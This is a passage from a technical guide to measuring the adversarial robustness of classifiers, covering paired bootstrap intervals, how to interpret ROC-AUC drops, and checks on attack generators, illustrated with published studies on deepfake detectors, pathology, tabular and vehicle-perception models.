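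Zhao and colleagues then trained 80 digit classifiers with different layer sizes, regularisation and amounts of training data. They report a strong correlation between accuracy and average $\Delta z$ but give no coefficient. They suggest using this distance to evaluate classifiers when no labels are available.

Part of this relationship may come from changes in the true digit. The search stops when the prediction changes, whether or not the digit is still the same. Against an accurate classifier, it may have to continue until a 3 looks like an 8, and the new prediction is then correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large steps can change the class. In a small survey, people thought 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made against LeNet. A large $\Delta z$ can therefore show that a classifier's predictions follow the meaning of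 an image, but it is weak evidence of resistance to faint noise.

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, compared perturbations in pixel space and latent space, using gradients to search both. They trained classifiers on digits, faces and scenes, some in the ordinary way and some on images with heavy noise. Noise training made classifiers much more robust in pixel space. When telling bedrooms from churches, an ordinary classifier with 98.0% accuracy changed its prediction after an average scaled L2 change of 0.0031, while a noise-trained one with 93.5% accuracy required 0.0167, over five times as much.

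The latent distances correlated with accuracy instead, and did not correlate consistently with robustness in pixel space. In later experiments with more classifiers, the correlations with pixel robustness were small on these three tasks, positive for some latent measures and negative for others. Latent distance also depends on the quality of the generative model and on how thoroughly the tester searches. It can supplement a pixel budget in tests of natural variation, but a tester concerned with deliberate, faint changes still needs the pixel budget.

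### Putting an interval around the result

The tester should first run the clean test set through the classifier twice, because changes in software, batch size or hardware can flip a few predictions without any attack. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of shrinking decision models, describes reporting flips in excess of this rerun rate. If 0.4% of predictions change on a rerun and 2.5% change after the attack, the attack accounts for about 2.1 percentage points.

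A different test set would also have given somewhat different results. The paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by resampling the one test set that the tester has:

1. Make a table with one row per input, holding its true label, clean prediction and score, and perturbed prediction and score.
2. Draw $n$ rows at random from the $n$ rows, putting each one back before the next draw. Some rows will appear several times and others not at all. Always draw whole rows, so that each copy stays with its original.
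3. Recalculate every measure on the drawn rows, including the denominators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results for each measure. The values at 2.5% and 97.5% of the way through the list are the ends of a 95% interval.

Suppose one draw from the invented table gives pairs 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8. Five of the eight predictions flip, so the flip rate is 62.5%. The classifier labeled five of the originals correctly but mislabeled the perturbed copies of four of those, so the attack success rate is 80%. Over many draws, the 95% interval for the flip rate runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, so eight pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

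Pairing matters most when the effect is small. In the example at the start of this section, accuracy fell from 90% to 88% on 1,000 inputs. Treating the originals and copies as independent samples gives an interval for the drop of about −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, so the drop could be due to chance. If the attack made 20 correct predictions wrong and corrected none, the paired interval is about 1.2 to 2.9 points. If it made 60 wrong and corrected 40, the paired interval is about 0 to 4 points.

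If a test set contains related inputs, such as ten scans from each patient, the tester should draw patients instead of scans and keep all of a patient's pairs together. Almeida Felicio follows the same principle. The 802 altered models come from only 54 combinations of model and text, so the study calculates its intervals over those combinations or over whole models. To compare two classifiers on the same inputs, the tester should use the same drawn rows for both and record the difference each time.

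The bootstrap fails when no predictions flip. With 1,000 predictions, every resample would then have a flip rate of 0 and the interval would run from 0 to 0, even though the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Resampling inputs also doesn't capture random variation between training runs. *Shapes are not enough* repeats its attack on networks trained from different random seeds to see how much the results vary. For a test of one fixed classifier, the equivalent is to train the generator several times and report the spread of flip rates next to the bootstrap interval.

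## Reading a drop in ROC-AUC

The eight invented pairs contain four positive and four negative cases, which make 16 combinations of one positive with one negative. On the clean inputs, the positive case scores higher in 12 of the 16, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. On the perturbed inputs, it scores higher in only six, so the ROC-AUC is 0.375, and the AUC drop is also 0.375. That drop is large, but it doesn't measure how far the scores moved, in which direction, or how many decisions changed. A simple model of the scores makes the drop easier to interpret.

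### From shifted scores to ROC-AUC

Suppose the scores of the negative cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of the positive cases follow one with mean $d$ and the same standard deviation. Pick one case of each class at random and subtract the negative score from the positive one. This difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is $d$ and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. The classifier has ordered the two cases correctly if the difference is above 0, so

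$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With $d = 2.326$, the ROC-AUC is $\Phi(1.645) = 0.95$.

Now suppose a generator lowers every positive score by $s$ and raises every negative score by $s$. The gap between the two means shrinks from $d$ to $d - 2s$, and the spreads stay the same, so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d - 2s}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

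If the generator changes only one class, the gap shrinks by $s$ instead of $2s$. For $d = 2.326$ the two cases compare as follows:

| Shift $s$ | AUC if both classes move | AUC if one class moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 1.163 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 2.326 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

An attack that alters only one class has to move the scores twice as far to cause the same drop in ROC-AUC as an attack that alters both. A drop from a test that altered only the positive cases is therefore not comparable with a drop from a test that altered both classes, and a published result is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

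In the table, equal shifts also don't produce equal drops. When both classes move, the first half unit lowers the AUC by 0.12 and the next lowers it by 0.23. AUC changes fastest with separation when it is around 0.5 and barely changes near 0 and 1. Under this model, a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 takes a combined shift of 0.96, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.56 takes only 0.14. When two classifiers start from very different clean AUCs, it helps to convert each AUC to a separation, $d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$, and compare how much each one lost.

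In practice, the two classes' scores often have different spreads, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives a more general formula that divides the gap between the means by $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}$ instead of $\sqrt{2}$. Probabilities can't follow a normal distribution, since they stop at 0 and 1. But ROC-AUC stays the same if every score goes through the same increasing function, so the formula still applies if the scores look normal on some scale, such as that of the raw scores the classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. The shift $s$ is then a distance on that scale.

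### Near the clean value, near 0.5 and near 0

If the ROC-AUC barely moves, either the classifier resisted the changes or the attack was poor. The RAID benchmark has a clear example of a poor attack, in which two detectors kept an ROC-AUC of at least 0.93 when Eddoubi and colleagues used changes made against detectors of a different design. The two would have looked robust on that result alone, but they fell from 0.99 to 0.00 under a full-access attack with the same budget. Like most published AUC drops, these results come from gradient attacks that search afresh for each image, so they aren't evidence about trained generators.

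An ROC-AUC near 0.5 means that the score ranks positive cases above negative ones no better than chance. The generator may, for example, have mixed the scores of the two classes together, or it may have pushed half the positive cases below every negative one and left the other half above them all. In the second case the classifier still works perfectly on half of the positives, and the tester would want to know which half. A histogram of the perturbed scores, with one colour per class, quickly distinguishes the two cases.

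Near 0, the ranking has reversed: almost every positive case scores below almost every negative one.

Eddoubi and colleagues also released a fixed set of altered images, made by attacking seven detectors at once, and tried it on detectors that had played no part in making it. They altered both classes, real photographs as well as generated images. Three of those detectors gave these ROC-AUCs:

| Detector | Clean | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 | Budget 32/255 |
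|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

AIDE and OmniAID start with about the same ROC-AUC. AIDE gradually loses its ability to rank generated images above real ones as the attack budget grows, while OmniAID's ranking is already reversed at the smallest budget. AIDE may simply have less in common with the seven detectors under attack, so this difference doesn't show that it is more robust. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore treat their images as a one-way test. A detector that fails is not robust, but one that passes might still be vulnerable to an attack on that particular detector.

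They summarise each result as a relative drop, the fall in ROC-AUC divided by the clean value, and call this the "attack success rate". It differs from the attack success rate defined earlier, which counts predictions. A relative drop treats 0 as the bottom of the scale, although a classifier already does no better than chance at 0.5. At 16/255, a detector called DDD fell from 0.89 to 0.67, a relative drop of 25%, and another called Effort fell from 0.70 to 0.56, a relative drop of 20%. Effort had the smaller relative drop, but it started only 0.20 above chance and lost about 70% of that lead, while DDD lost about 57% of its lead. It is safest to report the clean and perturbed values themselves, since readers can calculate any ratio they like from them.

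### Why a reversed ranking shows control

Suppose an attack did nothing but scramble the scores, by adding random noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to each one. The means would stay where they were and the spreads would grow, so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2 + 2\tau^2}}\right).$$

With $d = 2.326$, noise three times as large as the original spread lowers the ROC-AUC from 0.95 to 0.70, and noise ten times as large lowers it to 0.57. As the noise grows, the ROC-AUC approaches 0.5 but never crosses it. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* proves that, with normal scores, the ROC-AUC is above 0.5 exactly when the positive cases have the higher mean. To get well below 0.5, an attack has to push the positive mean below the negative mean, which requires moving the classes in different directions or by different amounts.

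An attack can shift the two classes' scores differently in several ways. A per-input attack normally uses the true label to push each score in the wrong direction. A tester may alter only the positive cases. A single generator that alters both classes without labels must infer from each input which way to push the score, so if it drives the ROC-AUC close to 0, it has in effect learned to recognise the classes.

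A value slightly below 0.5 is much weaker evidence. With 50 positive and 50 negative cases and scores that carry no information, the standard error of the ROC-AUC is about 0.06, so 0.42 could easily be due to chance. The paired bootstrap gives an interval for the drop. The ROC-AUC on clean data also needs checking, because a classifier can rank badly even without an attack. Two of the published detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues considered had a ROC-AUC of about 0.45 on the clean images before retraining.

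### Flipping the labels

Swapping all the labels reverses whether each pair is correctly ordered, and ties still count as half. Therefore

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{flipped}} = 1 - \text{AUC}.$$

For the eight perturbed pairs, 0.375 becomes 0.625. Reversing the scores has the same effect as swapping the labels, and doing both changes nothing.

The rule matters when a study reports a high ROC-AUC for attacked inputs as a success for the attacker, as the mammogram study did. A reader comparing two papers needs to know which labels each one used. The rule applies only if every label changes. If a tester relabels just the positive cases, the test set has no positives left and ROC-AUC is undefined.

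If an attack has reversed a classifier's ranking, reversing the scores would work well on the attacked inputs but would lower the ROC-AUC on clean inputs from 0.95 to 0.05. An attacker who knew the defender was doing this could evade the classifier by leaving their inputs unmodified.

### Access, budget and the number of classes

Carlini and Farid (2020) produced the best-known reversals in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, where they attacked a detector of synthetic images that had a ROC-AUC of about 0.95. These were also gradient attacks, and they altered only the fake images. With full access to the detector, they reduced the ROC-AUC to 0.0005 by changing no more than the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. At that value, the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be synthetic than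 a randomly chosen real photograph about once in 2,000 tries.

For the attack without access to the target, they trained their own detector, which was noticeably worse (ROC-AUC of 0.85 against the target's 0.96). They altered images to attack their own detector, which reduced its ROC-AUC to 0.003. The same images reduced the target's ROC-AUC to 0.22. They call this the weakest attack in the paper, but it still reversed the target's ranking.

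Under the normal model, the full-access attack moved the fakes' scores by about 7 standard deviations and the other attack by about 3.6, a much larger difference than the AUC drops of 0.95 and 0.74 suggest. These figures are rough because a normal curve is unreliable that far out in its tail. An attack that moves scores much further than it needs to would probably still work after a moderate improvement in the detector, which the AUC drop alone wouldn't reveal.

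The two classes also weren't equally easy to attack. Carlini and Farid could make half of the fakes pass as real by changing 1% of the pixels, but they had to change just under 7% to make half of the real photographs pass as fake. The model therefore needs two separate shifts, one for each class, in place of $2s$. When a test alters both classes within the same perturbation limit, most of the drop in ROC-AUC may come from one of them.

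Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked three more recent detectors that have no trained classifier. These detectors encode an image, rebuild it with part of an image generator, and treat a close match as a sign that the generator made the image. The attack again altered only the fakes, changing them so that they no longer rebuilt well. The detectors' ROC-AUC generally fell to 0.5 or lower once the budget reached 3/255 or 4/255. ROC-AUC suits such detectors because they come without a threshold, and a threshold that works well for one set of images may work badly for another.

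Testing at only one attack strength would have missed much of what Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. They trained networks to identify the subtype of a cancer from microscope slides, tested them on patients from a different hospital, and applied a gradient attack at three strengths.

| Task and network | Clean | Low | Medium | High |
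|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer, three subtypes, convolutional network | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney cancer, three subtypes, vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Stomach cancer, two subtypes, convolutional network | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |

At the low budget, the convolutional kidney classifier looks nearly robust. Tripling the budget lowers its ROC-AUC by nearly a fifth, and doubling the budget again takes the ROC-AUC below 0.5. The vision transformer had almost the same clean ROC-AUC but was far more robust, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the clean results.

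The stomach classifier's ranking reversed completely, while the kidney classifier's ROC-AUC fell only to 0.429. The kidney classifier started from a much higher value, but part of the difference may also come from how ROC-AUC works with three classes. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues use a micro-average, which treats each patient as three yes-or-no questions, one per subtype, and pools all the scores. If an attack leaves every patient with a score of 0.90 for one wrong subtype, 0.08 for the right one and 0.02 for the other wrong one, the classifier gets every patient wrong. But 0.08 is still higher than half of the pooled scores for wrong subtypes, so the micro-averaged ROC-AUC is 0.5. A classifier with a value of 0.429 could therefore be wrong about nearly every patient. With more than two classes, testers should also report accuracy and should not assume that 0.5 means the classifier is guessing.

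### When ROC-AUC hides a failure

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and a classifier can fail without any change in that order. Consider again the model with $d = 2.326$, with the threshold halfway between the two means, at 1.163. Suppose an attack lowers every score in both classes by 2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall (share of positives caught) | 88% | 20% |
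| False-positive rate | 12% | under 0.1% |
| Accuracy, with equal classes | 88% | 60% |

The AUC drop is exactly zero, so the test report would describe the classifier as perfectly robust, even though it now misses four out of five positive cases, which in a cancer screen would be people with cancer.

Such a shift is plausible, because a generator that adds nearly the same pattern to every input may well move all the scores the same way. Carlini and Farid made such a pattern, a patch of noise covering 1% of the image. Pasting it onto the fakes reduced the ROC-AUC from 0.966 to 0.085. If they had also pasted it onto the real photographs, those would probably have looked more real to the detector too, and the drop might have been much smaller, even though the patch would have fooled it just as often.

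The tester can detect this by computing ROC-AUC for three combinations of the clean and perturbed scores already collected. In the example, ROC-AUC is 0.95 when both classes are perturbed, 0.999 when only the negatives are, and 0.59 when only the positives are. The last value is the one that matters if the attacker controls only the positive cases, as a spammer does.

Lowering the threshold by 2 would completely undo the attack's effect, but only if every input had been attacked. When attacked and clean inputs are mixed, no single threshold suits both. If half of each class is attacked, the ROC-AUC of the mixture is 0.87.

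ROC-AUC can also fall without any decision changing. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and there are 100 positive and 100 negative cases. Sixty of the positives score 0.9 and forty score 0.4, while all the negatives score between 0.1 and 0.3. Every positive scores above every negative, so the ROC-AUC is 1. An attack then lowers the forty weaker positives from 0.4 to 0.05. The ROC-AUC falls to 0.6, but the decisions stay the same because those forty were already below the threshold.

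This drop makes no difference to a fraud team that only looks at cases scoring above 0.5. But the team can no longer catch all the fraud by lowering its threshold to 0.35, as it could have before the attack.

A report of a drop in AUC should therefore also give recall and the false-positive rate, before and after the attack, at the threshold people will actually use. These figures can still be misread. Carlini and Farid set their threshold to flag 5% of real photographs and report that a tiny distortion cut the share of fakes caught to 50%, which they describe as chance. But a detector that flagged images at random would catch only 5% of the fakes at that setting. In the normal model, catching 50% at a false-positive rate of 5% corresponds to a ROC-AUC of 0.88. A distortion five times as large cut the share to 0.1%, which is worse than chance.

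### The original task and the real-or-generated task

Some papers report a ROC-AUC that measures how well the classifier's scores separate generated inputs from real ones, rather than how well it still performs its task on altered inputs.

Steverson, Mullin and Ahiskali (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning Cyber Defenses Using Log Data*, report both kinds. Their detectors process login records from the computer network of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each detector learned to predict the next word of a record and gave high anomaly scores to records it predicted poorly. The team trained six versions with different amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off part of the neural network at each training step.

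They then trained a generator against each detector, a step the gradient attacks above did not involve. The generator learned by trial and error from the anomaly scores alone, without access to the detector's internals. It writes new records from scratch instead of altering existing ones.

| Dropout | Red-team records against the rest | Generated records against real ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.991 | 0.165 |
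| 10% | 0.992 | 0.272 |
| 30% | 0.992 | 0.329 |
| 50% | 0.990 | 0.277 |
| 70% | 0.987 | 0.422 |
| 90% | 0.933 | 0.680 |

The middle column measures performance on the original task, which is to use the anomaly score to pick out records from a red team, people playing the part of intruders. The last column measures how well the same score picks out the generator's records. That value was above 0.99 for all six detectors before the generator trained against them. A generator can fool a detector by writing the same safe record over and over, but recalculating the last column without duplicates hardly changed it.

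The two columns have different positive cases, so the difference of 0.83 between them for the first detector is not a meaningful drop in AUC. Nobody altered the red team's records, and the generator's records didn't have to describe an intrusion. A made-up record of somebody logging in to their own computer on a normal morning should get a low anomaly score. The 0.165 shows that the generator can write records that look more ordinary than real ones, which would help an intruder fill a log with plausible entries. It doesn't show that the detector would miss an intrusion. To measure that, a tester would have to alter the red team's records while preserving the intruders' actions, and then recompute the middle column.

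The values also have different meanings. In the last column, the best value for a generator meant to escape detection is 0.5, where this score cannot distinguish its records from real ones. At 0.165, its records tend to look more ordinary than real ones, and a defender who knew about the generator could look for unusually low scores.

The same confusion arises easily with detectors of AI-generated images, because their original task is to tell real images from generated ones. "Generated" here describes where an image came from, not whether an attack has since altered it. In the RAID images, the real photographs have been altered too.

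### What a large drop is evidence for

A large drop in ROC-AUC on the original task, with valid inputs and unchanged labels, shows that damaging changes exist within the budget. If a trained generator caused the drop on held-out inputs, the result also shows that a network can learn in advance how to make such changes. This is a stronger finding than a per-input attack can give, because it means the classifier's mistakes follow a pattern that carries over to new inputs.

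The drop doesn't measure how often such changes occur by chance. A generator is trained to produce the worst changes it can, while the errors caused by a dusty lens or a miscalibrated sensor aren't selected to change the prediction. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, instead define the probability that an error that could really occur changes the prediction for a given input. To estimate it, a tester represents these errors as a probability distribution, draws many of them (Scher and Trügler used 10,000 per input), adds each one to the input, and counts how often the prediction changes.

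The distance to the nearest adversarial example can't replace this probability. One of their examples is a classifier that answers "positive" only if two measurements both exceed their limits. Suppose one input is 1 unit above the first limit and far above the second, and another is 1 unit above both. The nearest adversarial example is equally far from each input. But if each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the prediction changes 16% of the time for the first input and 29% for the second, because either of the second input's measurements can fall below its limit. Errors can also be larger in some directions than in others, and the probability then depends on whether the large ones point towards the place where the prediction changes.

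Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on real data and found that the measures ranked the inputs differently. Their most practical case is a network that predicts poor visibility at the airport in Graz, Austria, from ten weather variables. The weather data included uncertainty estimates for every hour, so the researchers didn't have to guess the size of the errors. The chance of a change was close to zero for many predictions and never above 50%, which an adversarial test could not have shown.

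Their method works only with few input variables, because nobody can draw enough random errors to explore every direction in a large image. The gap between natural and adversarial changes usually widens in high dimensions, as a later calculation with 100 features illustrates. The noise comparison in RAID is consistent with this, since random noise did far less damage than attacks within the same limits. A tester worried about ordinary faults should simulate them directly and report the result separately from the AUC drop.

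The drop also doesn't show that a real attacker could make the changes. Sometimes the file format alone prevents them. Carlini and Farid's first attack found changes so small that saving the picture as an ordinary PNG file erased them, because the format rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels. They had to design a second attack that survived the rounding. The pathology attack may have the same weakness. If its highest strength, 0.0015, is on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, it is less than half of one level, so rounding would restore the original image. An attacker would then probably need to alter the numbers inside the hospital's software rather than just swap image files.

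Compression can also weaken an attack. Eddoubi and colleagues saved their altered images as JPEGs of ordinary quality before running the detectors on them. For the detectors built on CLIP, a widely used network trained on pictures and captions, the relative drop at 16/255 shrank from 87–98% to 45–67%, which is still enough to make a detector unusable.

The attacker's access to the classifier also matters, but withholding it is not reliable protection. Eddoubi and colleagues tried their ready-made images on two commercial detectors whose internals they had never seen. Sightengine recognised 66% of the 50 generated images before the attack and none afterwards, while HIVE went from 60% to 44%. Fifty images is a small sample, but Sightengine's fall from 33 to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

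A real attacker may also have easier options than the test allows, in which case the size of the AUC drop within an 8/255 budget hardly matters. Carlini and Farid point out that somebody who needs a fake profile picture doesn't need one particular face. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, they can upload different pictures until one gets through, which takes ten tries on average. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can also crop, resize or recompress a picture, which often lowers the share of fakes caught by more than ten percentage points.

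## Checking that the generator is strong enough

A large drop in ROC-AUC under valid changes proves that the classifier has a weakness, because the tester has the inputs that caused it. A small drop is much weaker evidence that the classifier is robust, since the generator may have learned badly.

### Why the perturbed ROC-AUC is an upper bound

Suppose a tester could try every allowed change to every input, keeping the lowest score for each positive case and the highest for each negative one. The ROC-AUC of those scores is the worst-case ROC-AUC. No generator can push a positive case below its lowest possible score or a negative case above its highest. Any pair that is in the right order in the worst case is therefore also in the right order after the generator's changes, so

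$$\text{AUC}_{\text{worst case}} \le \text{AUC}_{\text{perturbed}}.$$

The measured AUC drop is a lower bound on the worst-case drop. This bound holds exactly for the test set used, but for inputs in general there is also sampling error, since another test set would have given a somewhat different value. It is therefore safer to quote the upper end of the bootstrap interval for the perturbed ROC-AUC.

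The same reasoning shows how to combine several attacks. For each positive case, the tester keeps the lowest score from any attack, and for each negative case the highest. The clean score also competes, because an attacker can always leave an input alone. The result can be far lower than any single attack suggests:

| | Clean | Generator A | Generator B | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
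| Positive 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Positive 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Negative 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Negative 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| ROC-AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Each generator puts only one pair in four in the wrong order, but together they reverse the ranking completely. (If the classifier itself has random layers, its scores vary from run to run, and picking the worst of many noisy scores exaggerates the damage. The tester should then average each score over repeated runs first.)

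### Four kinds of generator on tables

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained adversarial generators that missed weaknesses in the classifiers they targeted. They adapted the generators from four existing generative models for tables. Three were GANs (WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN), and the fourth was TVAE, which compresses a record and reconstructs it. They trained each type against three neural network classifiers (TorchRLN, VIME and TabTransformer) on four datasets, which cover phishing websites (URL), hospital patients (WiDS), credit applicants (Heloc) and faulty steel plates (FSP).

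Every generator came in three versions: without the repair step for invalid records, with repair only after training, and with repair both during and after training. The team tuned the loss weights and learning rates, and averaged the results over five runs. For comparison, they ran two gradient attacks designed for tables and a genetic algorithm called MOEVA, which improves a population of altered records by trial and error and needs no gradient.

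Only the WGAN generators raised the error substantially on most of the datasets. This table shows the range over the three classifiers, using the best of the three WGAN versions in each case:

| Dataset | Error on clean data | Best WGAN generator | Two gradient attacks | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 0.04–0.09 | 0.34–0.73 | 0.59–0.94 | 0.55–0.86 |
| WiDS | 0.19–0.22 | 0.16–0.22 | 0.41–0.61 | 0.41–0.64 |
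| Heloc | 0.26–0.28 | 0.77–0.95 | 0.27–0.38 | 0.99–1.00 |
| FSP | 0.24–0.37 | 0.50–0.73 | 0.23–0.46 | 0.74–0.92 |

On WiDS, a tester who used only the WGAN generators would have concluded that all three classifiers were robust, although other attacks succeeded on up to 64% of records. The other three generator types did little better on WiDS, with success rates no higher than the clean error rate. On other datasets, their success rates were mostly near or below the clean error rate, with occasional exceptions such as a TVAE generator that reached 60% against one Heloc classifier.

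On Heloc, by contrast, the gradient attacks barely exceeded the clean error rate, and the generators exposed most of the weakness. MOEVA did at least as well as every other attack in nine of the twelve dataset-classifier pairs. But it too fell short on URL, where it reached 0.86 against one classifier and a gradient attack reached 0.94.

Some success rates are lower than the classifier's error rate on clean data, even though an attacker who changed nothing would still benefit from the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The paper doesn't explain this, but it is probably due to how success is defined. An altered record counts only if it changes the prediction, stays within the budget and obeys the rules between columns, and the rate is calculated over all records. Suppose a classifier gets 190 of 1,000 clean records wrong, an error rate of 19%. If only 500 of the generator's 1,000 outputs are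 valid and 150 of those count as successes, the success rate is 15%.

The effect of the repair step supports this reading. Repair after training raised the success rate in 38 of the 48 combinations of generator, dataset and classifier, and repair during training raised it in 37. For one Heloc classifier, repair raised the WGAN generator's success rate from 0.31 to 0.93, so the unrepaired generator had scored low mainly because its records broke the rules. On URL, repair after training made no difference to the CTGAN and TVAE generators, whose rates stayed between 0.00 and 0.07, and their outputs may have been too far from the originals. A tester can avoid rates below the clean error by restoring the original record whenever the output is invalid or over budget, then counting all wrong answers.

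The size of the budget is unclear. A successful change must have an L2 length below 0.05 according to the text, but the caption of the main results table gives 0.5. If each column runs from 0 to 1, the larger budget would let one column change by up to half its range, and the smaller by only a twentieth. The comparison between attacks still holds if they all had the same budget, but comparisons with another study's rates are unreliable until the correct budget is known.

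### AdvGAN on the MNIST challenge

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues entered AdvGAN in a public contest to attack a robust classifier of handwritten digits, which its creators had trained on adversarial examples. The paper reports "88.93% accuracy" with white-box access and "92.76%" with black-box access. These are the classifier's accuracies on the altered digits, not the attack's success rates. The classifier got 11.07% of the digits wrong in the first case and 7.24% in the second.

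| White-box attack | Accuracy left to the classifier |
|---|---|
| One gradient step | 95.23–96.29% |
| Many gradient steps | 93.66–93.79% |
| Slow optimisation | 91.69% |
| AdvGAN | 88.93% |

The ranges cover two choices of loss. A tester who stopped at the many-step attack would have reported an error rate of about 6%, even though other inputs raised it to 11%. Of these attacks, the trained generator gave the tightest upper bound on the classifier's worst-case accuracy, 88.93%, but the true value could be lower.

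### Detectors of AI-generated images

In a more recent comparison, Awad and colleagues measured how many AI-generated images four detectors still caught after an attack. They used images from five image generators, which gives 20 detector-generator pairs. Before any attack, the detectors caught 90.36% of the images on average.

| Attack | Average recall afterwards |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.71% |
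| MIG, a per-input attack | 1.56% |
| MuMoDIG, a per-input attack | 0.35% |
| PGD, the standard many-step gradient attack | 2.9% |

All four attacks show that these detectors fail under white-box attack, but the differences between their results are weak evidence of which is strongest, partly because the budgets were unequal. The per-input attacks could change each pixel by at most 16/255, while the trained network had only a penalty on its typical change, with no cap per pixel. Its typical (root-mean-square) change was 5.7 brightness steps out of 255, about the same as MuMoDIG's and smaller than MIG's 7.2. The network was also trained with only one seed, and recalls were so close to zero that a stronger attack could hardly lower them further. A smaller budget would have separated the attacks better.

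Averages also hide an attack's failures on individual detectors. PGD reduced recall to zero on three detectors, so its 2.9% average comes entirely from the fourth, RINE, which must have kept about 12%. The trained network fooled RINE completely. MIG left GramNet with 17.6% recall on images from one generator, so testing that pairing with MIG alone would have made GramNet look more robust than it is.

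### Five checks on the generator

Most checks on the generator take little compute, and the tester should run them before attacks that take much more. They can rule out an obviously weak generator, but none can prove that a generator is strong.

The first check is to compare the generator with random noise of equal size. For an L-infinity budget, the noise should move every input value by the full budget, up or down at random. Noise drawn uniformly from the whole allowed range has only 58% of that root-mean-square size, so comparing the generator with it makes the generator look better than it is. The noise should also go through the same clipping and repair as the generator's output.

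This comparison can expose a badly set-up attack. In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which vehicles share processed sensor data to detect objects that one vehicle alone might miss. They altered one vehicle's data, using the same budget for every attack. They then measured average precision, which combines how many objects the system finds with how many of its detections are correct. A perfect system scores 1.

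| System | Clean | Random noise | 50 steps, poor step size | 500 steps, well tuned | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 0.866 | 0.744 | 0.822 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| STAMP | 0.899 | 0.716 | 0.727 | 0.136 | 0.063 |
| CodeFilling | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.848 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| GenComm | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.785 | 0.369 | 0.768 |
| UniTrans | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.299 | 0.062 | 0.128 |

On HEAL and STAMP, a standard 50-step gradient attack did less damage than noise because of its step size. The budget let large values in the data change more than small ones, but the attack moved every value by the same step, based on the average limit. At that step size, a value can move at most 2.5 times the average limit over the whole attack, so a value whose own limit is ten times the average can reach only a quarter of that limit. When the team scaled each step to the value's own limit, the 50-step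 attack lowered HEAL's precision to 0.373.

Next, the tester trains the generator from several random seeds. The vehicle study used three, and the standard deviation across them was at most 0.007 for most systems, but 0.049 for GenComm at the smaller of two budgets. When results vary that much between seeds, a few more runs may well produce a stronger generator.

The third check compares the AUC drop on the generator's training inputs with the drop on held-out inputs, since a large gap suggests that the generator memorised its training examples. If both drops are small, either the generator failed to learn a good attack or there was none to learn. To find out which, the tester can fit a fresh copy of the generator network to each of a few test inputs.

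Wang and colleagues fitted a separate network to each test frame, using 500 training steps. On HEAL, these networks lowered precision to 0.217, about the same as the shared generator did. On GenComm, they lowered it to 0.350, while the shared generator lowered it only to 0.738 in that comparison. The network could therefore represent damaging changes to GenComm's data that the shared generator didn't find in a single pass. GenComm reconstructs the shared data using fresh random noise each time, and a single pass cannot adapt to that noise.

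The fourth check is diversity. For two changes $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{\delta_i \cdot \delta_j}{\|\delta_i\|_2\,\|\delta_j\|_2}.$$

The similarity between the generator's changes to two inputs is 1 if the changes have the same pattern and near 0 if they are unrelated. An average near 1 over random pairs of inputs means that the generator adds almost the same pattern everywhere. This doesn't prove that the generator is weak, because a fixed pattern can still greatly lower the classifier's performance. In the vehicle study, though, fixed patterns and other simple changes left precision 0.19 to 0.65 higher than the generator did.

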